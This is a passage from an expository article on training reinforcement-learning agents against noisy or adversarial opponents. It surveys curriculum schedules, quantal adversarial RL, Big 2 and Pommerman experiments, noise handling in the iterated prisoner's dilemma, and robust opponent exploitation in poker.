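Easy-first training also had a large advantage when 20 to 80% of the labels were randomly shuffled. Like a lucky result, a wrong label rewards the wrong answer. At noise levels of 20% and 60%, however, the best schedules never moved on to the noisy images, so the benefit came from filtering out bad data.

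The equivalent for a noisy opponent would be clean training, which has the drawbacks already described. Unlike a mislabeled image, which is an error in the data, an opponent's slip is part of the game.

A random order would also do well in the running example. If an agent meets slip rates of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, the average is 0.45. It then needs about 11 games per move, the same as with half clean and half fully noisy rounds. Fiorucci mixed slip rates this way within each batch of tic-tac-toe training, rather than raising them in order.

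Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, calculated how the order of training examples affects learning in a simple model. One small network, the teacher, labels examples as positive or negative, and another, the student, is trained to learn the rule. Only half of the inputs affect the label, and the variance of the other half determines how hard an example is. This variance is 0 in easy examples, so the irrelevant inputs are blank, and 1 in hard examples.

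An agent is in a similar position when it sees a long history of an opponent's moves, most of which do not help predict the next one. The resemblance is partial because the teacher's labels are always correct, so the model covers accidental patterns in what the agent sees but not rewards that depend on luck.

If the student sees each example only once and all settings are tuned, easy-first order works best, followed by random order and then hard-first. Easy-first order speeds up learning but raises final accuracy only slightly, and its advantage disappears when nearly all inputs are relevant. With small sets of examples, hard-first order can be the best. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that the noise in the hard examples may then be too disruptive to learn from, so seeing the clean examples last helps.

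If the student's starting weights are large, easy-first order loses its advantage once the hard examples begin. One likely reason is that the irrelevant inputs are blank in the easy examples, so until those inputs start to vary, only a general pressure toward smaller weights corrects the weights on them. A noiseless opponent has the same drawback for an agent with a long memory, because the agent gets no practice at ignoring random moves.

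The order makes no difference if the student trains on each set of examples until it fully converges. In this model, the last set has only one best solution, and the student reaches it from any starting point. The student therefore loses what it learned from the easy examples, much as a constant learning rate erases the effect of a clean start in the running example.

To preserve the earlier learning, Saglietti and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the student's current weights and its weights at the end of the easy stage. With this penalty, the curriculum can greatly improve the final accuracy. For a Q-learning agent, an equivalent would be to pull its estimates back toward their values at the end of the noiseless stage. The pull would need tuning, since too strong a pull would keep the agent from learning that noise has changed the best move.

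## Starting from random opponents and making them more competent

Many curricula for games reverse the rising-noise order and start with an opponent that moves at random. Both approaches go from easy to hard, but they are based on different assumptions about which opponent is easy. Which one is easier depends on the game and on whether the agent should win, exploit the opponent's habits or withstand an attack.

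### Winning: random play is usually weak

In most games, a player who moves at random plays badly, so even a beginner wins often enough to learn something. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained agents for a four-player card game in which a player of average strength wins 25% of the time. The best agent won 90% of its games against three players who chose random legal moves, but only 44% against three who followed a set of sensible rules.

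A simpler game shows why a beginner may need weak opponents first and strong ones later. Two players take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile of 31, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The winning strategy is always to leave a multiple of three. A beginner who moves at random wins about half of its games against a random opponent. A perfect opponent wins after any mistake, so the beginner has to get eleven moves right in a row. If the opponent takes one stick whenever it is in a losing position, the beginner wins one game in 2,048.

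The easiest lesson in this game is to take both sticks when two are left. A beginner can practice this in about a third of its games against the random opponent, but in only one in 1,024 against the perfect opponent. Once the agent has learned the endgame, it needs a stronger opponent to learn the opening. If it already plays the rest of the game perfectly, a wrong first move makes it lose one game in 1,024 against a random opponent and every game against a perfect one.

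### Exploiting: random play can be perfect play

In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent is harder to beat than one that chooses uniformly at random. If both players choose this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. An opponent with habits is easier to exploit. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an opponent that always plays rock. An agent that plays the equilibrium strategy still averages 0 against it, while one that always plays paper earns 1 per round.

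Slips bring the cycling opponent in the running example closer to this equilibrium, but they make a perfect player in the stick game worse.

### Withstanding an attack: random opponents teach risky habits

Suppose an agent can deliver a package over a bridge for 3 points or by road for 1. An opponent guards one of the two routes, and the agent earns nothing if it chooses the guarded one. If the opponent picks at random, the bridge averages 1.5 points and the road 0.5, so the agent learns to take the bridge every time. An opponent that notices this will always guard the bridge, and the agent will earn nothing.

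The safest policy takes the bridge a quarter of the time and averages 0.75 whatever the opponent does. The random opponent makes the task easy, but the best policy against it is the worst possible policy against an attacker. An agent that has to withstand attacks must at some point train against a competent opponent.

### How Quantal Adversarial RL works

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues train simulated robots against opponents that start out random and gradually become competent. Their method, Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), builds on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a protagonist to perform a task such as walking and an adversary to disrupt it by pushing it around. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The two agents take turns training, and each stays fixed while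 the other learns.

RARL aims for a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to reach by trial and error because best responses can change abruptly. In the delivery game, the agent's best response is always to take the bridge if the opponent guards it 74% of the time, and always to take the road at 76%. QARL smooths out such jumps by rewarding both players for acting randomly:

max_π min_μ J(π, μ) + β H(π) − α H(μ)

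Here π is the protagonist's policy, μ is the adversary's, and J is the protagonist's average return. H is the *entropy* of a policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. The protagonist maximizes the whole expression and the adversary minimizes it, so each gains from a more random policy. The *temperatures* β and α set how strongly the objective rewards randomness for the protagonist and the adversary, respectively.

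At the solution, both players choose actions by softmax:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(J(s, a) / β) and μ(b | s) ∝ exp(−J(s, b) / α)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". J(s, a) is the protagonist's expected return if it takes action a in state s while the adversary follows its policy, and J(s, b) is defined the same way for the adversary's action b. The two policies form a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player responds to the other's actual behavior, but imperfectly. The economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995.

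*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives the general definition, under which every action must have a nonzero probability, better actions must always be more likely than worse ones, and the probabilities must change continuously with the expected payoffs. The slipping opponent of the running example doesn't meet this definition, because when it slips it chooses a bad move as often as a terrible one.

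Lowering α makes the adversary more rational. The delivery game is small enough to calculate the equilibrium at each temperature. In the table, the agent is fully rational (β is close to zero), and the last column gives its average score against an attacker who knows its policy.

| Opponent's temperature α | Opponent guards the bridge | Agent takes the bridge | Agent's score against an attacker |
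|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 65% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 75% | 52% | 0.48 |
| Close to 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |

Lowering the opponent's temperature thus moves the agent continuously from the risky policy to the safe one. Above a temperature of about 2.7, the agent gains nothing by changing its policy, so a curriculum could skip most of that range.

### How QARL lowers the temperature

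QARL doesn't use a single temperature. It keeps a gamma distribution, which is a distribution over positive numbers, and shifts it toward zero. Each of the 200 iterations has four steps:

1. Draw several adversary temperatures from the current distribution.
2. Train the adversary at these temperatures while the protagonist stays fixed.
3. Train the protagonist while the adversary stays fixed.
4. Estimate the protagonist's average return and update the distribution.

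The update in the last step solves a constrained problem:

minimize D(p_new ‖ p_target), subject to E[J] ≥ ξ and D(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ 0.5

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The target distribution has a mean temperature of 0.001, which is close to full rationality. The first constraint requires the protagonist's expected return under the new temperatures to be at least a threshold ξ. If the return has fallen below ξ, the temperature stays the same or rises. The second constraint limits the size of each step, so the first update can lower the mean temperature from its initial 0.05 to no lower than about 0.043.

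Reddi and colleagues describe the initial adversary as completely random, but that would require an infinite temperature, and its temperature is 0.05. Once the adversary has learned to estimate returns, it is about seven times as likely to choose a push that lowers the protagonist's return by 0.1 points more than another. How random its choices are depends on how much its forces can change the return.

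The threshold ξ is deliberately low. For a one-legged hopping robot, it was 5, while the trained protagonist scored 46 against an adversary. The curriculum therefore stops only when the protagonist is failing almost completely, which avoids the stalling that a demanding score threshold can cause.

### What the experiments found

Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, walking and running, with ten training runs per method. After training, they froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. They also tested the protagonists without an adversary, changing the simulated masses and friction instead.

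The table shows the average change in score compared with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary. All the other methods trained against one.

| Method | Against a new adversary | With changed masses and friction |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with random perturbations of the updates (MixedNE-LD) | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Maximum force rises linearly (CAT) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
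| Maximum force rises with performance (Force-Curriculum) | −14.7% | −3.3% |

QARL is the only method that beat SAC on both tests. The 48.7% average improvement overstates its typical advantage because a few tasks with very low scores have a large effect on the average. In one, where a hopping robot has to stand, QARL scored 12 and SAC scored 4, which counts as a 200% improvement. Going by the printed scores, QARL's lead on the median task was about 26% with changed masses and friction, and about 2% against a new adversary.

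QARL was not the best method on every task. On the task of swinging up a pendulum, it scored 216 against the adversary, compared with 262 for RARL and 217 for SAC. Its clearest win over RARL came on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and earns a reward only when the pole is nearly upright. QARL scored 203 on that task, SAC 188, RARL 47 and CAT 2. A strong adversary can keep a beginner from reaching the reward in this task, just as the perfect opponent in the stick game keeps a beginner from reaching the last two sticks.

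Force-Curriculum differs from QARL mainly in raising the adversary's strength instead of its rationality, so its poor results suggest that this choice matters. An adversary with little force can still be rational, so the protagonist may adapt to its particular behavior. On a task where a robot catches a ball in a cup, the Force-Curriculum agent scored 476 against an adversary but only 63 without one, so it may have learned to depend on the adversary's pushes.

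In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The QARL agent learned to anchor itself with one leg and move with the others, and it could withstand winds four times as strong as those in training. The RARL agent learned a policy that did not solve the maze.

### Does the temperature schedule explain the gain?

Reddi and colleagues also varied parts of the method on a few tasks, and the limit on the size of each temperature step had the largest effect. On the cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, QARL scored 184 with the usual limit of 0.5, but 0 with limits of 0.7 and 1.0. It scored 158 with a limit of 0.1 and 142 with a limit of 0.2. Large steps changed the adversary too quickly for the protagonist to adapt, while small steps left too little time for the adversary to become rational.

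They also compared the performance-based schedule with a linear decrease in temperature. With changed masses and friction, the performance-based schedule scored 260 on a running robot and 28 on a hopping one, while the linear schedule scored 233 and 19. SAC, which had no adversary, scored 230 and 23, so the linear schedule brought no clear benefit over SAC on these tasks.

These differences are uncertain because QARL's score varied between experiments. In the main comparison, it scored 43 on the hopping robot instead of 28. This 15-point gap is larger than the 9-point gap between the two schedules.

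The performance threshold mattered less. On the running robot, thresholds of 20 and 30 gave scores of 265 and 267, while 5 and 100 gave 234 and 233. A threshold that is too low lets the temperature fall too fast, and one that is too high stops it from falling.

The experiments lack a random-order control, so part of the gain could come from QARL's adversary being more random than RARL's on average.

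### What became of the method

Later work both compares against QARL and builds on it. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used QARL to train a four-legged robot to avoid an obstacle that tries to get in its way. This robot succeeded more often during training than one trained with RARL, but each faced its own adversary, and QARL's is deliberately less competent at first. The QARL robot's success rate was 0.39 in a harder test with a highly rational moving obstacle and two static ones.

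*UACER* (2025) calls QARL the state of the art and extends it with an ensemble of critics, the networks that estimate returns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) groups QARL with other methods that control the adversary's strength during training. Other researchers' use of QARL is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the order of the temperatures causes the gain.

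*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) provides better evidence for tying difficulty to performance, because it compared two schedules with the same average exposure to disturbances over training. One schedule raised the probability of a disturbance linearly, and the other raised it according to the robot's performance. The linear schedule hurt performance under normal conditions, but the adaptive schedule largely avoided this. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly widens the range of possible disturbances only after the agent has made enough progress.

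*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the adversary separately in each situation. The attack must leave the agent able to close a set fraction of the gap between the worst-case return and the return without an attack. For example, if those returns are 0 and 3 points and the fraction is one half, the agent must still be able to earn 1.5 points. This keeps the task learnable even if the agent is much more vulnerable in some situations than in others.

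### Ordering opponents by their distance from equilibrium

QARL gradually changes one adversary. Li and colleagues instead collect many fixed opponents and put them in order to train the In-Context Exploiter, a model that learns to exploit new opponents from the record of play so far, without changing its weights.

Counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that starts from random play and gradually approaches an equilibrium, generates many of the training opponents. Saving the strategy after each step gives a series of opponents that are increasingly hard to exploit. A separate agent learns to play against each opponent, and the model then trains on the records of this learning, starting with the weakest opponent. The training program returns to earlier opponents 10 to 30% of the time to keep the model from forgetting. Once the model has seen all the opponents, the program picks them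 at random.

At regular intervals, Li and colleagues also insert opponents with randomly generated strategies. Unlike an opponent that plays uniformly at random, one of these might play rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10% in rock-paper-scissors, a habit that an agent can exploit. Li and colleagues treat these opponents as generally easy and don't sort them.

The model did better with the curriculum than with opponents in random order, both against opponents like those in training and against new ones. Li and colleagues tested this only in two-player Kuhn poker, a very small card game, and only from the second player's seat. They describe the alternative as training without the curriculum framework, which also includes returning to earlier opponents, so the order may not be the only difference between the two versions.

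Sorting opponents this way would also fail in rock-paper-scissors. If the algorithm starts from uniformly random play, its first strategy is already the equilibrium, so an opponent that can't be exploited would come first. A developer would have to measure each opponent's distance from the equilibrium directly.

### Pommerman: easy opponents can take up too much time

Other results cast doubt on easy-to-hard ordering. *School of hard knocks* (Shelke, Meisheri and Khadilkar, 2021) compared six schedules in Pommerman, a game in which two teams of two try to blow each other up with bombs. All agents started from the same policy, which had learned by imitating a simple scripted player, and each trained for 100,000 games with the same algorithm (PPO) and rewards.

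The four opponents were a player that never moved, a scripted player that sometimes trapped itself with its own bombs, the same scripted player without bombs, and a player trained with reinforcement learning. After training, each agent played 500 games against each opponent. The table shows the results averaged over the four opponents.

| Training schedule | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All four opponents from the start | 67.6% | 6.7% |
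| 20,000 games against the static opponent, then all four | 69.6% | 8.2% |
| 40,000 games against the static opponent, then all four | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| 60,000 games against the static opponent, then all four | 53.8% | 13.1% |
| One opponent at a time | 65.0% | 8.9% |
| Harder opponents added in stages, easier ones kept | 69.2% | 9.0% |

Shelke and colleagues conclude that training against all opponents nearly from the start works better. Their results show most clearly that a long warm-up does harm. An agent that trained against an opponent that never moved learned to rush straight at it and lost skills it already had, such as avoiding bombs and exploring the board. A long warm-up also left fewer games for the other opponents. After 60,000 warm-up games, each got only 8,750.

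The results do not show that a gradual curriculum is worse. Each agent played about the same number of games against each opponent, whether training mixed all the opponents from the start, added them in stages or used them one at a time. Agents trained on the staged schedule won slightly more often than those trained on the mixed one, but also lost more often. The standard error of the difference in wins is about 1.4 percentage points from the test games alone, and Shelke and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Dropping each opponent before moving on to the next seems to have worked worst.

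Because the agents had already learned the basics by imitation, they had less to learn from easy opponents than a complete beginner would. Very strong opponents, however, can make agents too cautious. Shelke and colleagues cite earlier Pommerman research in which this happened to agents trained directly against a challenging opponent, much as it did to Fiorucci's tic-tac-toe model.

Whether the learned opponent was harder than the scripted player without bombs also depends on whether the goal is to win or to avoid losing. The staged schedule put the learned opponent last, as the hardest, but every agent won more often against it than against the player without bombs. For example, the agent that trained against all four opponents from the start won 68% of its games against the learned opponent and 46% against the player without bombs. It also lost more often to the learned opponent, 10% of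 the time compared with 5%.

### Big 2: opponents that improve with the agent

In *self-play*, an agent plays against copies of itself. The copies start out incompetent and improve along with the agent, so the developer doesn't have to rank opponents or choose a schedule. Patwa compared self-play against the current policy with two alternatives in Big 2, a card game in which players try to be the first to get rid of all their cards. In one alternative, the opponents included saved earlier versions of the agent. In the other, the agent always faced Smart, a deterministic, rule-based player.

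Each agent trained for 320,000 games and then played 1,000 test games against each type of opponent. The table gives the share of games won by agents trained with PPO. The Greedy opponent always plays its weakest legal cards.

| Opponents in training | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved earlier versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
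| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that trained only against Smart did worst, even when tested against Smart. An agent with unlimited training against Smart should learn the best response to it. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent keeps leading the game into similar positions, so the agent explores too little. Saved versions add variety, but the agent spends some games on opponents it can already beat.

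A simpler explanation is the amount of training data. In self-play against the current policy, the agent controlled all four seats and learned from each. Against Smart, it controlled only one, so it had about a quarter as many decisions to learn from in the same number of games. A fair comparison would give each agent the same number of decisions to learn from.

Patwa trained each agent only once, so the standard errors here account only for luck in the test games. In games against Smart, the agent trained by self-play against its current policy leads the Smart-only agent by about 2.6 standard errors, but it leads the agent trained with saved versions by only 1.3. A second learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each action from complete games, also did best with self-play against the current policy. With that algorithm, the agent trained only against Smart did better than the one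 trained with saved versions in all three tests.

Some randomness in the opponents may have helped. All the agents in the table received a small bonus for keeping their policies random. Without it, the agent trained in self-play won 37.1% of its games against Smart instead of 43.5%, and with twice the bonus it won 39.7%. In self-play, the bonus makes both the agent and its opponents more random, so it is unclear whether the agent benefited from its own exploration or from more varied opponents.

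A language-model experiment also favored a compromise between closely matched and varied opponents. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) trains a model against a pool of other models and uses a temperature to control how selectively it picks the next opponent. At a temperature of 20, the method switched abruptly from one opponent to the next. Progress was fastest at this setting, but training suffered when an opponent was poor. At 2,000, opponents were chosen so loosely that the model learned less. A temperature of 200 gave gradual transitions and the best balance between progress and stability.

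## Exploiting a pattern while ignoring accidents

A curriculum determines which opponents an agent meets, but the agent still has to judge whether an opponent that breaks its pattern has slipped or changed its strategy. Reacting to every slip would make the agent give up good replies for no reason, but if it ignores every surprise, it will keep trying to exploit a habit the opponent no longer has.

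### One defection or a change of strategy?

The *iterated prisoner's dilemma* is a standard game for studying this problem. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0. A well-known strategy, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

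In the noisy version, each move has a small chance of turning into its opposite. This *flip rate*, f, is half the slip rate ε of the running example, because a slip chooses between the two moves at random and so picks the intended move half the time.

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the agent has cooperated in every round. If the partner now defects, either its move flipped or it has switched to permanent defection. The agent gives a switch a prior probability of 2% and assumes that a partner that has switched defects every time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a switch after k defections in a row is

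0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 fᵏ)

| Defections in a row | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 4 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | 0.93 |

Each further defection multiplies the odds of a switch by 1/f, where f is the flip rate. This factor is 20 at a flip rate of 5% but only 5 at 20%. To be about 90% sure of a switch, the agent needs to see two defections in a row at the 5% rate and four at the 20% rate.

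How sure the agent should be also depends on how many points it would lose by being wrong. If the partner has switched, the agent loses 1 point each round it keeps cooperating, because it gets 0 instead of 1. If the partner only slipped and the agent starts defecting for good, both end up defecting, and the agent loses 2 points in nearly every remaining round. With fifty rounds left and a 90% probability of a switch, the agent loses 0.9 points on average by cooperating once more, and about 10 by defecting for good.

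### Noise can change the best policy

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever without noise, but a single flipped move makes them take turns defecting. If player A defects by accident, B defects in the next round, A copies that defection in the round after, and so on. Each player alternates between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 per round instead of 3. This continues until another flip restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection.

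In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each player averages 2.25. This holds at any flip rate above zero, because a lower rate only delays the decline. At a 5% flip rate, the probability that both players cooperate falls to 31% by round 20.

The table compares three policies against a tit-for-tat partner. *Grim* cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects forever. The right-hand column gives long-run averages when both players' moves can flip.

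| Agent's policy | Points per round, no noise | Points per round, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2.81 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 |
| Grim | 3 | 1.33 |

In the noiseless game, all three policies cooperate in every round against this partner, so training without noise rewards them equally. An agent trained only on noiseless cooperation may never learn how to respond to an accidental defection. A wrong response is especially damaging here compared with other positions that arise only through noise, because it loses more than half the points.

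Always cooperating does best here, but it earns almost nothing from a partner that has switched to permanent defection. A good policy therefore has to forgive accidental flips while still detecting a permanent switch.

### Symbolic noise detection

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, present a program called the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) that tries to do both. Its method, *symbolic noise detection*, relies on the fact that many strategies for this game are deterministic or nearly so. DBS works as follows:

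1. It models the partner with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the last round. At the start, it assumes that the partner plays tit-for-tat.
2. Where it has no firm rule, it estimates how often the partner cooperates in that situation and gives recent rounds more weight.
3. If the partner has made the same move several times in a row in one situation, DBS turns this into a firm rule.
4. If the partner breaks a firm rule, DBS keeps the rule for the time being and counts the violation. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero.
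5. If the count exceeds a threshold, DBS concludes that the partner has changed and begins to learn new rules. It keeps the old ones as provisional defaults until further evidence contradicts them.
6. It chooses its own move by searching ahead for the highest score against the current model.

The estimated frequencies in step 2 also smooth out noise, but they can change sharply when several flips occur close together. Au and Nau calculate that at a flip rate of 10%, two consecutive flips by one player occur in 84% of 200-round games, three in 16%, and four in 1.8%.

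The most successful version of DBS used a violation threshold of 4, even though three defections at the same flip rate already make a switch 95% likely in the Bayesian example. The higher threshold makes sense because ending cooperation by mistake does much more harm than waiting.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 competition with 165 programs, 200 rounds per game and a flip rate of 10%. Seven of them finished in the top ten, and the best came third with an average of 408.0 points per game. The two programs ahead of it averaged 433.8 and 414.1 points, but each had 19 helper programs that lowered their own scores to raise its score. With the helpers' scores included, those averages fell to 379.9 and 351.7.

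The next table compares the best DBS version with tit-for-tat and *tit-for-two-tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The percentages are shares of rounds against the 105 programs that were not on such teams.

| Program | Average score | Both cooperate | Program cooperates, opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best DBS version | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
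| Tit-for-tat | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

Tit-for-two-tats maintained cooperation as well as DBS did, but opponents exploited it more often. DBS forgave accidental defections but not all defections. Its nine versions also played one another, which may have raised their scores a little.

Au and Nau point out that a partner could exploit this patience by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and defecting now and then. DBS cannot distinguish such defections from flips. DBS is also less useful against a partner that chooses its moves at random, because it finds few firm rules to check those moves against.

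### Strategies trained with and without noise

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies for this game and entered them in two tournaments with 176 participants each, one without noise and one with a flip rate of 5%. They repeated each tournament 50,000 times. Two designs, a finite state machine with 16 states and a small neural network, finished in the top 15 of both tournaments whether they were trained with or without noise.

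| Design | Training | Points per round, clean tournament | Points per round, noisy tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | Clean | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| State machine | Noisy | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network | Clean | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Neural network | Noisy | 2.864 | 2.534 |

Training with noise gained 0.12 to 0.14 points per round in the noisy tournament and lost only 0.03 to 0.05 in the clean one. The two noise-trained strategies came second and third in the noisy tournament, behind DBS, which scored 2.573. (DBS needed about six times as much computing time as the noise-trained state machine, and it did not win at a flip rate of 1%.)

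A third noise-trained strategy, a lookup table of probabilities, scored 2.371, lower than several clean-trained strategies. Its only inputs were the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Harper and colleagues suggest that this record is too short to distinguish accidents from probes, apologies and retaliation.

These results are the opposite of the indoor-training effect, probably partly because of the training method. Although the paper's title refers to reinforcement learning, Harper and colleagues used evolutionary and particle-swarm algorithms, which judge a strategy by its total score and don't assign credit to single moves. The evolutionary algorithm, which produced the state machines and neural networks, tested each candidate many times against every training opponent, so luck largely averaged out. Clean training has less of an advantage when there are fewer false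 learning signals to remove.

Noise also means that a defection in this game can be an accident. The strategies trained without noise were trained against many defectors and learned to retaliate quickly, but every defection in their training was deliberate, so they had no reason to learn to allow for accidents.

Harper and colleagues compared only one trained strategy per design and condition, so the 50,000 repetitions don't measure how much the outcome of training varies. They did not test a schedule of rising noise.

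### Exploiting a habit seen in only a few games

Mistaking luck for a habit can also lose points. A rock-paper-scissors opponent that has just played rock five times in a row may always play rock, but a player who chooses uniformly at random also produces about eight runs of five or more identical throws in 1,000 rounds. Playing paper every time earns 1 point per round if the habit is real but loses 1 per round if the opponent notices and switches to scissors. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) notes that an opponent may fake a habit to lure the agent into this response.

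Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, limit this risk with *restricted Nash responses*. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains the idea, the agent assumes that the opponent follows the suspected habit with probability p and otherwise plays rationally, knowing what the agent believes. The agent therefore maximizes

p × (score against the habit) + (1 − p) × (score against the best counter)

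For the suspected habit of always playing rock, the solutions are:

| Value of p | Agent's policy | Score if the opponent always plays rock | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible gain at one third of the risk. Switching at random between the safe policy and the full best response gains less for the same risk. If the agent plays paper in a third of the rounds and chooses uniformly in the rest, its worst-case score is also −0.33, but it gains only 0.33 against the opponent's habit.

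Johanson and colleagues report that in two-player Texas hold'em, their strategies were much more robust than full best responses and still exploited the opponent's suspected habit. According to *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, strategies computed with p around 0.95 or 0.99 can win nearly as much as a full best response while being much less exploitable.

With a single p, the agent treats every part of the model as equally reliable, even if it has seen some situations hundreds of times and others only twice. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that restricted Nash responses need many observations and can overfit the model. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) introduces *data-biased responses*, which address this by setting p separately for each decision point, so the agent can rely more on the model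 where it has more data. Johanson and Bowling report that the method performs well in limit Texas hold'em even with very little data.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) add an explicit limit on the worst-case loss. They tested their method mainly in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game. The agent counts the opponent's actions in twelve types of situation and calculates a confidence interval for each frequency. These intervals stay valid however often the agent checks them, whereas an ordinary interval checked after every hand would eventually produce a false alarm.

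The agent assumes a habit only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Even then, it assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows. It then computes responses for different values of p and calculates exactly how much each would lose on average against a perfect opponent. It plays a response only if this loss is at most 0.15 chips per hand.

Li and Huang tested this against 24 scripted opponents, with ten runs of 800 hands each. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the hands and the largest worst-case loss of any strategy the agent played, both in chips per hand.

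| Method | Gain | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Random switching between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, p chosen within the loss limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Random switching won slightly more than the restricted responses but risked about fourteen times as much. Choosing p during play gained only 0.016 chips more than fixing p at 0.5, so its main benefit is that it guarantees a limit on risk. Against a subset of six opponents, fixing p at 0.7 risked 0.248 chips per hand.

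The limit also protected the agent against an opponent that faked a habit and then punished the response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand on average, compared with 1.25 for the same system without the limit.

This caution slows learning. Li and Huang estimate that detecting a rise in one action's frequency from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations, while 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each type of situation. Of twelve opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the agent exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Calculating the worst case exactly also requires a game small enough to search completely.

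### Memory as a filter

Remembering more of the past can help an agent recognize an opponent's pattern despite noise. If the agent in the running example sees only the opponent's actual moves, a slip by the opponent can make the agent lose its place in the cycle.

An agent that uses only the last move correctly predicts the next move in the opponent's cycle with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and earns (1 − ε)² per round. An agent that remembers the last three moves can estimate the opponent's position in the cycle from each one and choose the most common estimate.

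| Slip rate ε | Remembers one move | Remembers three moves | Knows the place in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

These figures apply to an agent that already knows how to use its memory. While an agent is still learning, a longer memory also exposes it to more accidental patterns.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (Tasbas, Sahin and Ure, 2023) tests memory in a simulated duel between two aircraft. The agent has to get behind the enemy, but noise distorts its readings of the enemy's position and heading. The agent's neural network receives the latest reading alone or a stack of the last two, four or eight. The table gives the highest score for each condition.

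| Noise in the enemy's position | One reading | Two readings | Four readings | Eight readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.3 | 105.1 | 106.9 | 104.6 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
| 40 | 19.1 | 34.4 | 40.0 | 45.5 |

Stacking makes no clear difference when the readings are accurate, but it more than doubles the score at the highest noise level. From level 10 upward, stacking eight readings helps about as much as halving the noise. Averaging eight readings of a stationary target would reduce the noise by more than half, but the enemy moves 4 to 8 meters per step, so the network has to combine old positions with an estimate of the enemy's movement.

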